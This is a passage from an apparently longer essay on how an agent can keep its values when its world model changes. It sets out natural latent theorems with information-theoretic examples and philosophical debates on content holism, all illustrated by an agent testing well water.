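Suppose Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's mediates. Alice expects $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ always to be equal, and so does Bob, since he makes the same predictions. Given any value that Bob's latent can take, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. But two quantities that are independent and always equal can't vary. If the first had some result with a probability $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, then with probability $p(1-p)$ the first would have that result and the second wouldn't. So each value of Bob's latent determines a single value of Alice's.

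The second theorem gives the condition under which Alice can count on this without knowing which latent Bob uses. When her latent mediates, every latent that Bob could use to explain the two observables determines hers if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The "if" part follows from the first theorem. For the "only if" part, Bob can use $X_1$ itself as his latent, because once you know $X_1$, learning it again adds no information about $X_2$. He could equally use $X_2$. If Alice's latent can be worked out from Bob's in both cases, it can be worked out from each observable alone, which is redundancy.

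The second theorem has to assume that Alice's latent mediates. Without this assumption, as a reader pointed out in a discussion with Wentworth and Lorell, a "latent" that always has the same value would qualify, since Bob can determine a constant without knowing anything.

The first theorem is more useful for an agent with a goal because it requires only that the valued concept be redundant. If the concept also mediates, it is a natural latent. Two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so they carry the same information even if they have different labels.

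### How much of the old theory this uses

The proof also shows how to find the counterpart. For each value of the new latent, the agent uses its new model to find the possible values of $X_1$ and applies its old rule $f_1$ to them. They all give the same result, so the agent doesn't have to choose among them. This produces de Blanc's map $\phi$ for one concept, without a search that could stop at a poor local optimum.

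In the exact case, the agent can recover a rule like $f_1$ from its predictions alone. This matters because a holist will ask where $f_1$ came from, since a rule for reading "safe" off a batch of strips depends on beliefs about strips. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) explains how to recover the rule, using a result that Gács and Körner published in 1973. You draw a line between a value of $X_1$ and a value of $X_2$ whenever the two can occur together. The lines join the values into separate clusters, and the name of the cluster is the most informative variable that you can read off each observable separately. In the example with three coins, there are two clusters, one for each result of $c$, so an agent that had forgotten how the coins work could reconstruct $c$ from a list of the combinations that can occur.

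This partly answers Quine. The agent may need a large body of theory to make its predictions, but once it has them, it can identify this latent without the theory. But the predictions have to cover both observables together. If Alice knows only that all four values of $X_1$ are equally likely, and likewise for $X_2$, she can't tell that they share anything.

In an earlier version of the result, Wentworth and Lorell add a variable for the rest of the world. It can be related to the two observables in any way, as long as Bob's latent still makes the observables independent and the variable provides no more information about Alice's latent than either observable already does. The result can therefore apply to two chunks of gas surrounded by more gas that affects both of them.

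The guarantee is weaker if Bob's latent is very large. His latent could be the complete state of his model, and then the theorem implies only that this state determines Alice's concept. The counterpart is local only if some small part of the new model mediates.

The agent at the well might be lucky in this respect. Suppose again that its new model has separate variables for "free of germs" and "free of poisons", and that both affect the strips and the villagers' health. Only the pair mediates between the strips and health, because given just one variable, they would still be related through the other. So if the agent could once determine "safe" from either the strips or the villagers' health alone, and the new model makes the same predictions about both, the pair determines "safe".

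### When the conditions hold only roughly

No strip is perfectly reliable, so the agent needs a version of the theorem that tolerates errors. Wentworth and Lorell measure errors in bits. One bit is your uncertainty about a fair coin. For a yes-or-no question where one answer has probability $p$, your uncertainty is

$$h(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

so a probability of 0.9 leaves about 0.469 bits.

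The redundancy error for an observable is the average uncertainty that remains about the latent once you have seen that observable. The mediation error is the number of bits that the observables still tell you about each other once you know the latent. If Bob's latent has mediation error $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$, and Alice's has redundancy errors $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, then knowing Bob's latent leaves you with an uncertainty about Alice's of at most

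$$\epsilon_{\text{med}} + \epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2.$$

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with Carol, who has a coin of unknown bias. She considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and records the median, meaning whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are the observables. The coin's bias mediates between them exactly, because the flips are independent once you know it. The median is nearly redundant, because the two batches usually have the same one.

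The first batch determines its own median exactly. Given only the second batch, the average uncertainty about that median is about 0.058 bits. Nearly all of this comes from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half, where the median is hard to predict. Wentworth and Lorell apply the larger redundancy error to both batches and get a bound of about 0.12 bits for someone who knows the bias. Counting the two errors separately gives a bound of 0.058 bits, because the first batch's error is zero. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

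The median is a good model for a valued concept with a threshold. If "safe" means having fewer than a certain number of germs per glass, two independent batches of tests will usually agree on whether a well is safe, unless its count is close to the threshold. How well the concept translates depends on how many wells are borderline. Likewise, if Carol knew that her coin's bias was between 0.47 and 0.53, even someone who knew the exact bias would be left with about 0.64 bits of uncertainty about the median.

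#### Adding noise to the shared bit

The two kinds of error have different effects, as two changes to the example with $c$, $a$ and $b$ show. First, let $a$ and $b$ agree 90% of the time. The observables then share $1 - 0.469 = 0.531$ bits of information that $c$ doesn't explain, so $c$ is no longer a natural latent. But both observables still show $c$, so every latent that mediates between them still determines $c$.

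If $a$ and $b$ are independent again, and the second observable shows the wrong result for $c$ a tenth of the time, the original $c$ still mediates. But someone who sees only the second observable has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about $c$.

| Version of the example | Mediation error of $c$ | Redundancy errors of $c$ | Most that a mediating latent can leave uncertain about $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
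| $a$ and $b$ agree 90% of the time | 0.531 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Second copy of $c$ is wrong 10% of the time | 0 | 0 and 0.469 | 0.469 |

The limit in the last row is exact, because Bob could use the second observable as his latent. If that observable shows heads, Alice's best estimate of the probability that $c$ is heads is 0.9.

An agent that wants to keep its concept when it moves to a new world model should therefore care more about whether different observations agree on when the concept applies than about whether the concept explains everything those observations have in common.

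#### The cost of noise

Even slight noise rules out exact natural latents in many cases. Suppose the first observable is a fair bit and the second is a copy of it, except that 1% of the time a random bit replaces the copy. *Two classical answers* points out that the observables still share 0.955 bits of information, but every combination of values is now possible, so all the values join into one cluster. The only variable you can determine with certainty from either observable alone is a constant.

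You might hope to find a better latent than $c$ for the case with a 10% error. A latent that fully explains why the two copies tend to match has to carry at least 0.873 bits of information about them, although they share only 0.531 bits. Aaron Wyner found this minimum in 1975. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) connects the two numbers with a rule that holds for any latent $\Lambda$ and any two observables. Let $I$ stand for the number of bits that one thing tells you about another. Then

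$$I(\Lambda; X_2 \mid X_1) + I(\Lambda; X_1 \mid X_2) = I(\Lambda; X_1, X_2) - I(X_1; X_2) + I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

The left side is a milder kind of redundancy error, which measures how much you would still learn about the latent from each observable after seeing the other. The last term on the right is the mediation error. If a latent fully explains the match, that term is zero and the left side is at least $0.873 - 0.531 = 0.342$ bits, so at least one of the copies lacks some information about the latent that the other contains.

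Wentworth and Lorell describe the bias of a die as approximately natural if you roll it 1,000 times and treat the two halves of the rolls as the observables. But *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* calculates that someone who has seen one long run still learns roughly half a bit about the bias from a second run of the same length. Longer runs don't reduce this amount, because the second run always doubles the data and so halves the variance of the estimate.

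These claims can be reconciled. As the runs get longer, they share more information about the bias, so half a bit becomes a smaller part of the total. The remaining disagreement is about ever finer digits of the bias, and an agent that cares only about which side of a threshold the bias is on can ignore most of them.

### Valued concepts that are not natural latents

Natural latents don't always exist. Two flips of a coin with unknown bias have no good natural latent, because the bias connects the flips and one flip reveals too little about it. Natural latents are more likely to exist when the same information shows up in many places, as with temperature, or when something stays the same while the details around it are scrambled. A well that stays safe from January to June would be an example of the second kind if the January and June tests had nothing else in common.

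Wentworth and Lorell argue that different minds often arrive at the same concepts in practice. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down what it could mean before they heard it. This is good evidence that people share many concepts, but weaker evidence that these concepts are natural latents. Babies might share concepts because they have similar brains, which wouldn't help an agent whose new model is very unlike its old one.

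Even if a natural latent exists, it may not be what the agent values. Suppose the agent thinks its well is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and dips two batches of 100 strips, all from one box. As before, there is a 0.9 chance that the box is good, good strips are right 95% of the time, and bad ones turn blue half the time. Each batch will almost certainly be mostly blue, mostly white or about half and half. This three-way pattern is very nearly a natural latent. Whether the well is safe is not, because it doesn't explain why the second batch is half and half whenever the first is, and it can't be read off such a batch. It leaves about 0.469 bits of the dependence between the batches unexplained, and has a redundancy error of about 0.1 bits for each batch.

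The agent can make "safe" mediate by taking every strip from a different box, because the quality of one box is independent of the quality of another. With nine strips per batch, the redundancy error is only about 0.004 bits, so any other mediating latent would determine "safe" almost perfectly.

The translation still depends on auxiliary assumptions, but on a smaller scale. To choose good observables, the agent has to believe that the boxes are independent. If a hot storeroom could ruin all of them at once, using different boxes would have the same problem as using a single box. The agent therefore needs a few beliefs about strips to set up the translation, but still none about planets.

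Better observables don't help with some valued concepts. If no news of a missing person will ever arrive, you can't determine from any observation whether they are happy. A reader told Wentworth and Lorell that people often care about things that ordinary sensors fall far short of determining, and one of the two agreed. The agent can't use the theorem to guarantee that such a concept has a counterpart, but the theorem doesn't rule one out.

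Evaluative concepts raise a related difficulty. Suppose several groups of people see the same scene of someone burning a cat for fun, and they all call it cruel. For scenes like this, "cruel" could be close to redundant. For scenes of people fishing, the groups might disagree, and you could not infer the agent's own view from any one of them. The guarantee then covers the clear cases but not the ones the agent was unsure how to translate.

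### Agreeing about the observables

The theorems also assume that the two agents agree on the probability of every possible outcome for the chosen observables, though they may disagree about other observables. This suits an agent that has changed its model, because it can look for a part of the world where the old and new models still agree. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents this way to make concepts that will carry over to future theories.

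Newtonian mass shows how far such a guarantee extends. For bodies at everyday speeds, you can estimate mass from a body's weight or from how it responds to a known force, and the two estimates match. So mass is at least close to redundant, and relativity makes practically the same predictions about these measurements. A relativistic latent that explains them must therefore determine the old mass. But rest mass and relativistic mass both determine it for slow bodies, and the theorem doesn't settle which to use for fast bodies, where the old and new predictions differ.

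The agent's actions cause a similar problem. The theorems concern a fixed set of probabilities, in which the strips and the villagers' health always or nearly always match. If the agent learns to dye the strips, it can make them blue while the villagers are ill. Its two rules for recognising safe water then give different answers, and the theorems don't determine which it should follow.

#### Tiny mixtures

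Small differences between the agents' predictions can cause large errors in the translation. Wentworth and Lorell show this in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) for differences measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which de Blanc also used. Small errors in mediation and redundancy, however, cause only small errors in the translation.

The example is a communication line that carries a million random bits. If the line works, the output matches the input. If it's broken, the output is random and unrelated to the input. Alice gives a probability of only $2^{-50}$, about one in a quadrillion, to the line working, and Bob gives the same probability to its being broken.

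In Alice's model, the input and output have almost nothing in common, so a constant is a natural latent to within about a billionth of a bit. In Bob's model, the natural latent is the entire message. Their latents differ by a million bits, even though their predictions diverge by only about 50 bits, because 50 bits of evidence would be enough to make either of them take the other's view seriously.

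You could object that Alice and Bob don't nearly agree in any ordinary sense, since each is almost certain that the other is wrong about the line. Wentworth and Lorell consider this objection and suggest that a small divergence may be the wrong test of whether two sets of probabilities are close. They are reluctant to give up that test because it fits well with the rest of their mathematics. One reader questioned whether robustness was desirable at all, since a single decisive experiment can reasonably make scientists rethink how a whole system works.

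This last point isn't very reassuring for translating values, because an agent that has just seen a decisive experiment is the kind that needs a translation. If the experiment changes which natural latents exist, the agent can't use the theorem to translate its old concept.

Wentworth and Lorell also tried a latent made by drawing a new value for each observable from its probability distribution given the other observables. In the example, Alice's and Bob's latents still differ by about a million bits, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the line. A month later, Wentworth and Lorell added a proof of a general bound of this kind, which they call mediocre and which gets worse as the number of observables grows. In 2025 they still described approximate agreement as an open problem for the main theorems. They said that another version of the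 theory doesn't have this problem. That version is based on Solomonoff induction, which favours hypotheses that short programs can generate.

### Later extensions

An agent's latents often contain some randomness of their own, so they may not be exact functions of anything it observes. Wentworth and Lorell call a natural latent stochastic if it meets only the milder redundancy condition, that once you have seen one observable, the other adds no information about the latent. The guarantee above requires the stricter, deterministic kind, so it matters whether a good deterministic natural latent exists whenever a good stochastic one does.

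In August 2025 they announced a proof that it does, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen report that they worked through the proof for about 20 hours and found a fatal flaw. A year later David Lorell (2026) published a new proof in *Redux*, produced with the help of language models and checked with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The new proof shows that for any two observables with finitely many values, there is a deterministic latent whose total error is at most 1,771 times that of the best stochastic one.

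Contributors soon reduced the factor to 96, and one reported that it can't go below about 1.95. A factor of 96 is still too large for most purposes. The answer to a yes-or-no question contains at most one bit, so the bound is informative only if the stochastic latent's total error is below about a hundredth of a bit. The result also guarantees only that some deterministic latent exists, and that latent might not be the one the agent values.

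Another extension allows several concepts to overlap. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) explains, sorts latents by which observables they help to determine. One latent is above another if it contributes to all the same observables and some others. A model is a perfect condensation if, for every set of observables, the information in all the latents that contribute to the set adds up to the information in the observables themselves.

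Two perfect condensations of the same observables match when each latent is taken together with everything above it, but the individual latents need not match. A natural latent is the special case with nothing above it.

To see why the latents above are needed, suppose the agent takes two samples from each of two wells. Every sample shows whether the region's groundwater is salty and whether that well has germs. Salt and germs are independent, and each is as likely to be present as absent. The agent's old model has one salt variable for the region and one germ variable for each well. Its new model replaces the first well's germ variable with one that is true if the water has either salt or germs but not both.

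Neither the old germ variable nor the odd new one determines the other unless you also know the salt variable. So an agent that wants the first well to be free of germs has to translate "germs" and "salt" together, even if it doesn't care about salt, but it can ignore the germs in the second well.

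## Checking whether the value stays the same when other beliefs change

After an agent finds a counterpart for "safe water", it keeps learning about its strips, the storeroom and the villagers, and some of what it learns changes the beliefs it used to find the counterpart. If the value changes too, even a good translation won't stay good for long. The instability argument, a standard objection to content holism, implies that holists must accept this for every value the agent has.

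### The instability argument

Suppose that the content of each concept depends on all of an agent's beliefs, and that any change of belief changes every concept. The content of "safe water" then changes whenever the agent learns something. Because the agent states its goal in terms of safe water, its goal changes too, even if it has only learned more about how to reach that goal.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the cases Fodor and Lepore used to support this objection. If you once thought that dogs were good pets and now think they aren't, a holist has to say that you now mean something different by "dog" and "pet". So there is no single claim that you first accepted and then rejected, and you haven't really changed your mind. Similarly, two people who seem to disagree about whether dogs are good pets mean different things by the words, so they aren't contradicting each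 other.

Block adds a puzzle about someone who accepts the sentence "Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon" and later rejects it. If rejecting the sentence changes its meaning, it is hard to see how that person could have reasoned about whether to give up the original belief.

At the well, the agent believes that its strips work, then tests one in the control solution and finds that it doesn't. If the content of "safe" depends on what the agent believes about strips, the test changes what the agent wants. If the agent then starts boiling the water, you might think that it has become less sure the water is safe or that it has become more demanding about safety, and under content holism both descriptions are always true.

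This would make planning strange. An agent that cared about keeping its present values would have a reason to leave the control solution in its box. It also couldn't rely on a plan like "if the strip turns blue, the water is safe, so don't boil it", because seeing the strip would change what "safe" meant in the plan. Most people would take this as a reason to reject content holism, because they think they can learn how many elephants a zoo has without changing what they mean by "elephant".

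The agent doesn't have to accept content holism, which takes much more than Quine's prediction thesis to establish. But a smaller version of the problem remains. New beliefs about planets don't change "safe", but new beliefs about strips might, because the agent used its beliefs about strips to work out what "safe" predicts.

### Comparing profiles before and after

The agent can keep a copy of its old predictions and compare them with its new ones. If it becomes less confident that its strips are good, the averaged profile changes but the conditional profile doesn't, so only the averaged profile would indicate a new value. The conditional profile surely gives the right answer here, because the agent has learned something about a box of strips and has no reason to want anything different for the villagers.

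But the conditional profile can also change when the value doesn't. Suppose the agent learns that even good strips fade in sunlight, and lowers the probability that a good strip looks blue in safe water from 0.95 to 0.85. This changes an entry in the conditional profile, although the agent has again learned only about strips.

You could repair the profile by adding a condition, with one entry for good strips in the shade and another for good strips in the sun. This is reasonable in the example, but a translator who is always allowed to add a condition will never find a change. If the agent starts to call whatever is in its own well "safe", it could add the condition "unless the water comes from this well" to every old entry and claim that nothing has changed. This is a version of Quine's point that you can keep any statement by adjusting others.

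It helps to compare several kinds of evidence. After the discovery about sunlight, the agent expects different strip results from safe water, but its expectations about illness and about germs under a microscope stay the same. If the agent had relaxed its standard for safety, all three expectations would probably have changed together. This check can still mislead, because a large discovery such as germ theory may also change all three at once.

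### Asking the agent in advance

Another way to separate learning from a change of meaning is to ask the agent beforehand what it would conclude from a discovery. In 1956, H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson answered Quine's claim that no statement is immune to revision by arguing that people can give up a sentence either because they now think it false or because they have started to use its words in a new sense. Chalmers (2011), in *Revisability and Conceptual Change in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism"*, proposes this test for telling the two apart.

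He starts from Carnap's method for finding out what someone means by a word such as "Pferd", German for "horse". You describe possible situations and ask which things in them the person would call "Pferd". The pattern of answers is the word's intension, a function from possible cases to the things the word applies to. If the person would now answer differently about the same case, the meaning has changed.

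Suppose Fred says that all bachelors are untidy. Someone shows him a tidy unmarried man of 25, and Fred replies that the man isn't a bachelor, because bachelors must be over 30. Chalmers asks what Fred would have said earlier if someone had described such a man to him. If Fred would already have denied that the man was a bachelor, his later judgment was "prefigured", and he has used the word oddly all along. If he would have accepted the man as a counterexample, the judgment was "postfigured", and Fred has changed what he means by the word.

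This simple version has some obvious faults. A person may believe that 36 + 27 = 73 and stick to it in every case you describe, which would make the mistake true by meaning. Chalmers therefore asks what people would say if they reasoned ideally. He then gives a version with probabilities, which doesn't require anyone to consider a description of an entire possible world. Let $S$ be a sentence and $E$ all the evidence that a person gains between time 1 and time 2. If the person is fully rational and the content of $S$ stays the same, then

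$$P_2(S) = P_1(S \mid E).$$

The new probability of the sentence should equal its old probability given the evidence. If it doesn't, the person has been irrational or the sentence's content has changed.

We can apply this test to the well. An agent that is 80% confident that the water is safe and 90% confident in its strips should say beforehand that a white strip would lower its confidence in the water to about 30%. If it sees a white strip, learns nothing else and still says the water is 80% likely to be safe, something other than learning has happened. But if it also learned that the strips were bad, it would have predicted 80%, so the agent passes the test.

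The test also handles the case of the strips that fade in sunlight. The agent could have said in advance that, if it saw good strips fade, it would expect fewer of them to look blue, so its earlier beliefs already allowed for the new figure of 0.85. More generally, an agent can change its probability for every statement it understands and still follow the rule throughout. So even if every belief affected every other, learning would not have to look like a change of goals.

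A translator can use the same idea to prepare for hard cases. *Constructing the World, Chapter 7*, a handout on the argument, discusses Hilary Putnam's example of discovering that cats are robots controlled from Mars. You could ask someone who wants to protect cats whether the robots would count. You could also ask the agent whether water is safe if it harms visitors but not villagers. If the agent says no, but later calls such water safe after learning that its villagers are immune, it has probably changed its concept so that its well counts as safe.

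#### What the test misses

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. A rational agent whose concept stays the same will follow the rule, but an agent whose concept changes may follow it by coincidence. For example, suppose the agent predicts that seeing a white strip would leave it 30% confident that the water is safe. When it sees one, it starts using "safe" for water with some unrelated property that it thinks 30% of wells have. It still reports 30%, so the translator would have to ask about other evidence to notice the switch.

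The test also handles undecided cases awkwardly. An agent with no settled view on whether carbon-14 counts as carbon might give it a probability of one half even if it knew all the physics. If the agent later decides that carbon-14 does count, without learning anything more, its probability rises to 1, and the test counts the decision as a change in meaning. Chalmers also offers a version in which the meaning changes only if the probability goes from high to low or from low to high, so the decision doesn't count as a change. This second verdict seems better to me only if you think of the decision as filling a gap in the value, as it seems to in Yudkowsky's case.

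A more serious limitation, which the handout lists among the objections to the test, is that the agent may have no earlier probability to compare with its new one. This happens to De Blanc's agent in the corridor. Its old model has four squares, so three steps to the right from the left end always bring it to the right end. The real corridor has five squares, and after three steps the agent sees neither end. The old model gave this observation a probability of zero, so the probability of anything given the observation is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The test therefore fails in the kind of case where an agent has to replace its model.

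An agent could avoid this by always leaving some probability for hypotheses it hasn't thought of. But it would still have to estimate how likely the water is to be safe if one of those hypotheses is true, and it may have no idea. When it thinks of germs, it may have good reason to start again with new probabilities. The handout also mentions the objection that people can rationally revise their beliefs by resetting their starting probabilities. Under the test, an agent that does this has either been irrational or changed its concept, and neither description seems fair.

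#### Which probabilities fix the meaning?

A holist can also dispute what an agent's failure on the test shows. Suppose the agent lowers the probability of blue, given safe water and a good strip, from 0.95 to 0.80 without new evidence to justify the change. It may have begun to use "safe" more loosely, or it may have begun to use "good" more loosely and now call some old strips good. Or it may mean the same by both words and have made a mistake.

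The translator could check the probability of illness in safe water, which has nothing to do with the strips. If that probability hasn't changed, the translator would naturally attribute the change to "good", but this assumes that the link with illness is closer to the meaning of "safe" than the link with the strips. Somebody who thought that "safe" got its meaning mainly from the strips could say that "safe" has changed, and that the agent has also changed its mind about what makes people ill. Quine would say that only simplicity and convenience can decide between these accounts.

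Chalmers accepts part of this worry. His first version of the test assumes that the words used to describe the cases keep their meanings, and he notes that Quine's later argument about translation challenges that assumption. The version with probabilities also requires the evidence sentences to keep their meanings. An agent like de Blanc's can meet this requirement fairly easily, because its body fixes its possible observations. The requirement would be much harder to meet if the evidence included other people's reports about what was cruel.

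*Constructing the World, Chapter 7* draws a strong conclusion from the test.

Quine could show that you can hold any statement true without being irrational or changing its meaning only if no statement had a low probability given any possible evidence. The handout calls this obviously false. *Quinean Updates* replies that the criticism fails and that Quine's claims, properly understood, are largely consistent with Bayesianism. A follower of Quine might say that Quine was describing what some rational person could believe given suitable earlier beliefs, not what Fred could believe given his. An agent that began with great trust in the water and little in its strips would still call the water safe after a white strip, and it would pass the test.

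### Settling for similar content

The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on meaning holism reviews holists' replies to the instability argument. The most natural reply is that content can change as long as it stays similar. An agent applying this reply would keep most of what "safe" used to predict and accept small changes in the rest.

One difficulty is that people can talk about the same thing while sharing few beliefs about it, as when somebody who grew up in Omaha discusses the city with somebody who has only heard of it. Another is circularity. If two people mean similar things by "cat" because they share the belief that cats are mammals, they must already mean the same by "mammal", which a holist can't assume. An agent comparing its own two models is better off, because it can compare predictions about observations that both models describe in the same way.

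Block describes David Lewis's related suggestion that a thing can satisfy a description by fitting most of it. If three beliefs define a term, anything that makes two of them true fits. This lets people disagree about one belief and still mean the same thing, but it raises the risk that several things will fit. For example, relativistic mass and rest mass both fit much of what Newton believed about mass.

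#### Measuring instability in text

Some computer models of language are holistic in a way that makes similarity measurable. They represent each word by the words that appear near it in a large body of text, so adding new text can change the representation of every word. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024) built several such models in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* to see how much the representations changed.

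They began with Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words but a very small vocabulary. For each word, they counted how often each vocabulary word appeared within ten places of it. These counts give the word a position in a space with one dimension per vocabulary word. To measure how close two words were, they used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the words' lists of counts and is 1 if the directions are the same. Then they added a Hemingway story of just under 1,500 words and repeated the calculation.

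"Know" occurs 1,405 times in the novel and three times in the story. Its similarity to "understand" went from 0.95231 to 0.95284, and its nine nearest neighbours stayed the same, in the same order. "Glass" occurs twice in the novel and five times in the story, which takes place in a café. All nine of its nearest neighbours changed, from words like "chandeliers" and "prisms" to words like "saucer" and "waiter".

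Grindrod and colleagues use these results to distinguish two kinds of instability. Absolute instability is a change in a word's position, which happens to nearly every word. Differential instability is a change in a word's distances from other words. Rotating the whole space would change every position while preserving the distances, so only differential instability should count as a change of meaning. De Blanc ignored the names of states for a similar reason.

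They also compared a model trained on about 143 million words of Wikipedia with one trained on the same text plus 21 million words of philosophy. This time they used a neural network that learns to predict a missing word from the words around it. "Can" kept the same ten nearest neighbours, with the last two in reverse order. "Atomism" went from nine occurrences to 671 and kept seven of its ten neighbours, by a count of the published lists. The network starts from random settings, so some of the difference may come from training it twice rather than from the added text.

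These results suggest that part of a connected system can change without upsetting all of it. A word resists change roughly in proportion to how often and how consistently people have used it. This suggests that the agent should worry most about the valued concepts it rarely applies. For example, a few cases involving fish could change its concept of cruelty more than a thousand test strip results could change its concept of safe water.

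But a stable list of neighbours is not enough to keep a value stable, because words that appear in similar contexts may differ in ways that matter to a decision. In the first Wikipedia model, "must" is the second-nearest neighbour of "can", with a similarity of 0.89. An agent that confused the two would treat permission to boil the water as an order to boil it.

Grindrod and colleagues consider the objection that they haven't said how similar two meanings must be for communication to succeed. They answer that success may come in degrees, or that we can learn how much difference people tolerate by watching when they complain. In their example, you tell your host that you like peas and then find marrowfat peas on your plate. You discover the mistake at dinner and it does little harm, but an agent that waited for complaints about its use of "safe" would discover a mistake when the villagers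 fell ill.

### Fixing the referent, the context or the norm

Another reply divides meaning into wide content, which is roughly what a word refers to, and narrow content, which is the role the word plays in a person's thinking. If only narrow content is holistic, people can talk about the same city while thinking about it differently. Likewise, the agent would keep the referent of "safe" fixed, for example as water without dangerous germs or poisons, and let its beliefs about strips change freely.

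Narrow content would be the wrong thing for the agent to hold fixed, because it can change when someone learns an ordinary fact. Block imagines twins who grow up in different communities, one where "grug" means beer and one where it means whisky. At ten, they know nothing that would distinguish the two drinks, so the word has the same narrow content for both. By twelve, one has learned that grug is beer and the other that it is whisky, and the narrow contents differ. But a twin who wanted at ten to try grug one day still seems to want the same thing at twelve.

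An agent can hold the referent fixed only if something determines what it is. Fodor and Lepore asked why a word couldn't have the narrow content of "water" and refer to the number four. The agent also can't check the referent by inspecting its own model. Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that a different substance fills the lakes and comes out of the taps. Someone there could be internally just like you but use "water" to refer to that substance. So an agent that wants to keep the old referent still needs a way to find it, which was the original problem.

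Akeel Bilgrami replies that only some beliefs matter in any one context. When someone offers you sugar for your coffee, you both rely on the belief that sugar is sweet, and your beliefs about how farmers grow it don't matter, nor do theirs. Similarly, the agent could hold fixed the beliefs that matter for deciding whether people may drink from the well.

This fails if the agent changes its mind about one of those beliefs. Bilgrami would leave the disputed belief out of the content and keep only what both sides accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people act on their disputed beliefs, so the remaining content is less useful for explaining their actions. It also describes two people who believe that all sugar comes from sugarcane. If that belief helps to fix what "sugar" means in their conversation, they can't be wrong about it, even though sugar also comes from beet.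 At the well, two versions of the agent might both believe that clear water is safe. If that belief fixed the content of "safe", neither could discover that clear water is sometimes dangerous.

The last reply appeals to the inferences people should draw, rather than the ones they do draw. People infer different things from "this is gold" as they learn chemistry, but what they *should* infer about its atomic number stays the same. The agent would hold fixed the conclusions it ought to draw from "the water is safe", including ones it hasn't thought of yet. It could then be wrong now and learn later without changing its goal. A variant uses the inferences that a community or its experts accept, but experts also change their minds, so the concept would still change, with the group's beliefs instead of one person's.

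However, norms about what to infer can change with the facts. Whether you should infer that a gold ring costs less than a platinum one depends on this year's prices, but the meaning of "gold" doesn't change with the market. Whether you should infer that a villager will fall ill from drinking germs depends on whether the villagers are immune. The agent would have to decide which of these conclusions belong to the value. It would also have to know how much risk to accept, which is a question about what to value as well as how to use a word.

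The encyclopedia suggests that holists could combine these replies.

The most promising combination for the agent is probably to aim at a fixed referent and identify that referent using the agent's recorded answers about hard cases, since similar predictions alone would not rule out the wrong candidate.

### Drift, jumps and loss

A value can change in several ways, some much easier to detect than others. It drifts if it still covers nearly the same cases, jumps if it now refers to a different thing, and loses its referent if nothing in the new model corresponds to it any more.

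Suppose four wells in five are safe, the agent has good strips, and someone falls ill within a month at 2% of safe wells and 30% of unsafe ones. The table shows what the agent should expect when it calls a well "safe", depending on what it now means by the word. In the last column, someone has dyed the strip blue regardless of the water.

| What the agent now calls "safe" | Strip turns blue | Illness | Illness, with a dyed strip |
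|---|---|---|---|
| Safe water, as before | 0.95 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Safe water and a quarter of unsafe water | 0.90 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Whatever turns a strip blue | 1.00 | 0.024 | 0.076 |
| Something unrelated to the water | 0.77 | 0.076 | 0.076 |

The second row shows drift. Every figure moves a little, including those unrelated to strips, which lets the agent distinguish drift from a discovery about strips. Drift is most dangerous when it continues. If each revision raises the limit on germs in acceptable water by 5%, no single change looks important, but the limit more than doubles after 15 revisions. The agent should therefore compare each new version with the original as well as the previous one.

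In the third row, the value jumps from safe water to a sign of safe water. This jump is harder to see than the drift in ordinary conditions, because the probability of illness rises only from 0.020 to 0.024. It becomes obvious when somebody dyes a strip. The jump from rest mass to relativistic mass is similar, since the two hardly differ until something moves very fast. To detect a jump, the agent has to consider cases in which the candidates clearly differ, even if it has never encountered one. Asking it in advance about a dyed strip would work, provided it can already imagine dye.

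In the last row, "safe" has lost its referent. The figures are the same as for a well chosen at random, so calling the water "safe" gives the agent no information. This can happen when the new model merges states that the value distinguished. The absence of a natural latent is a weaker sign of a lost referent, since there may still be something to translate.

An averaged profile can wrongly suggest that a concept has lost its referent. If the agent becomes certain that all its strips are bad, it will expect a blue strip equally often in safe and unsafe water, just as it would if "safe" referred to nothing. The conditional profile distinguishes the two cases because it still includes what a good strip would show. Neither profile helps with a hope about a missing person, because that hope predicts nothing. An agent that took the lack of predictions as proof of a lost referent would stop caring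 about someone who may well be alive.
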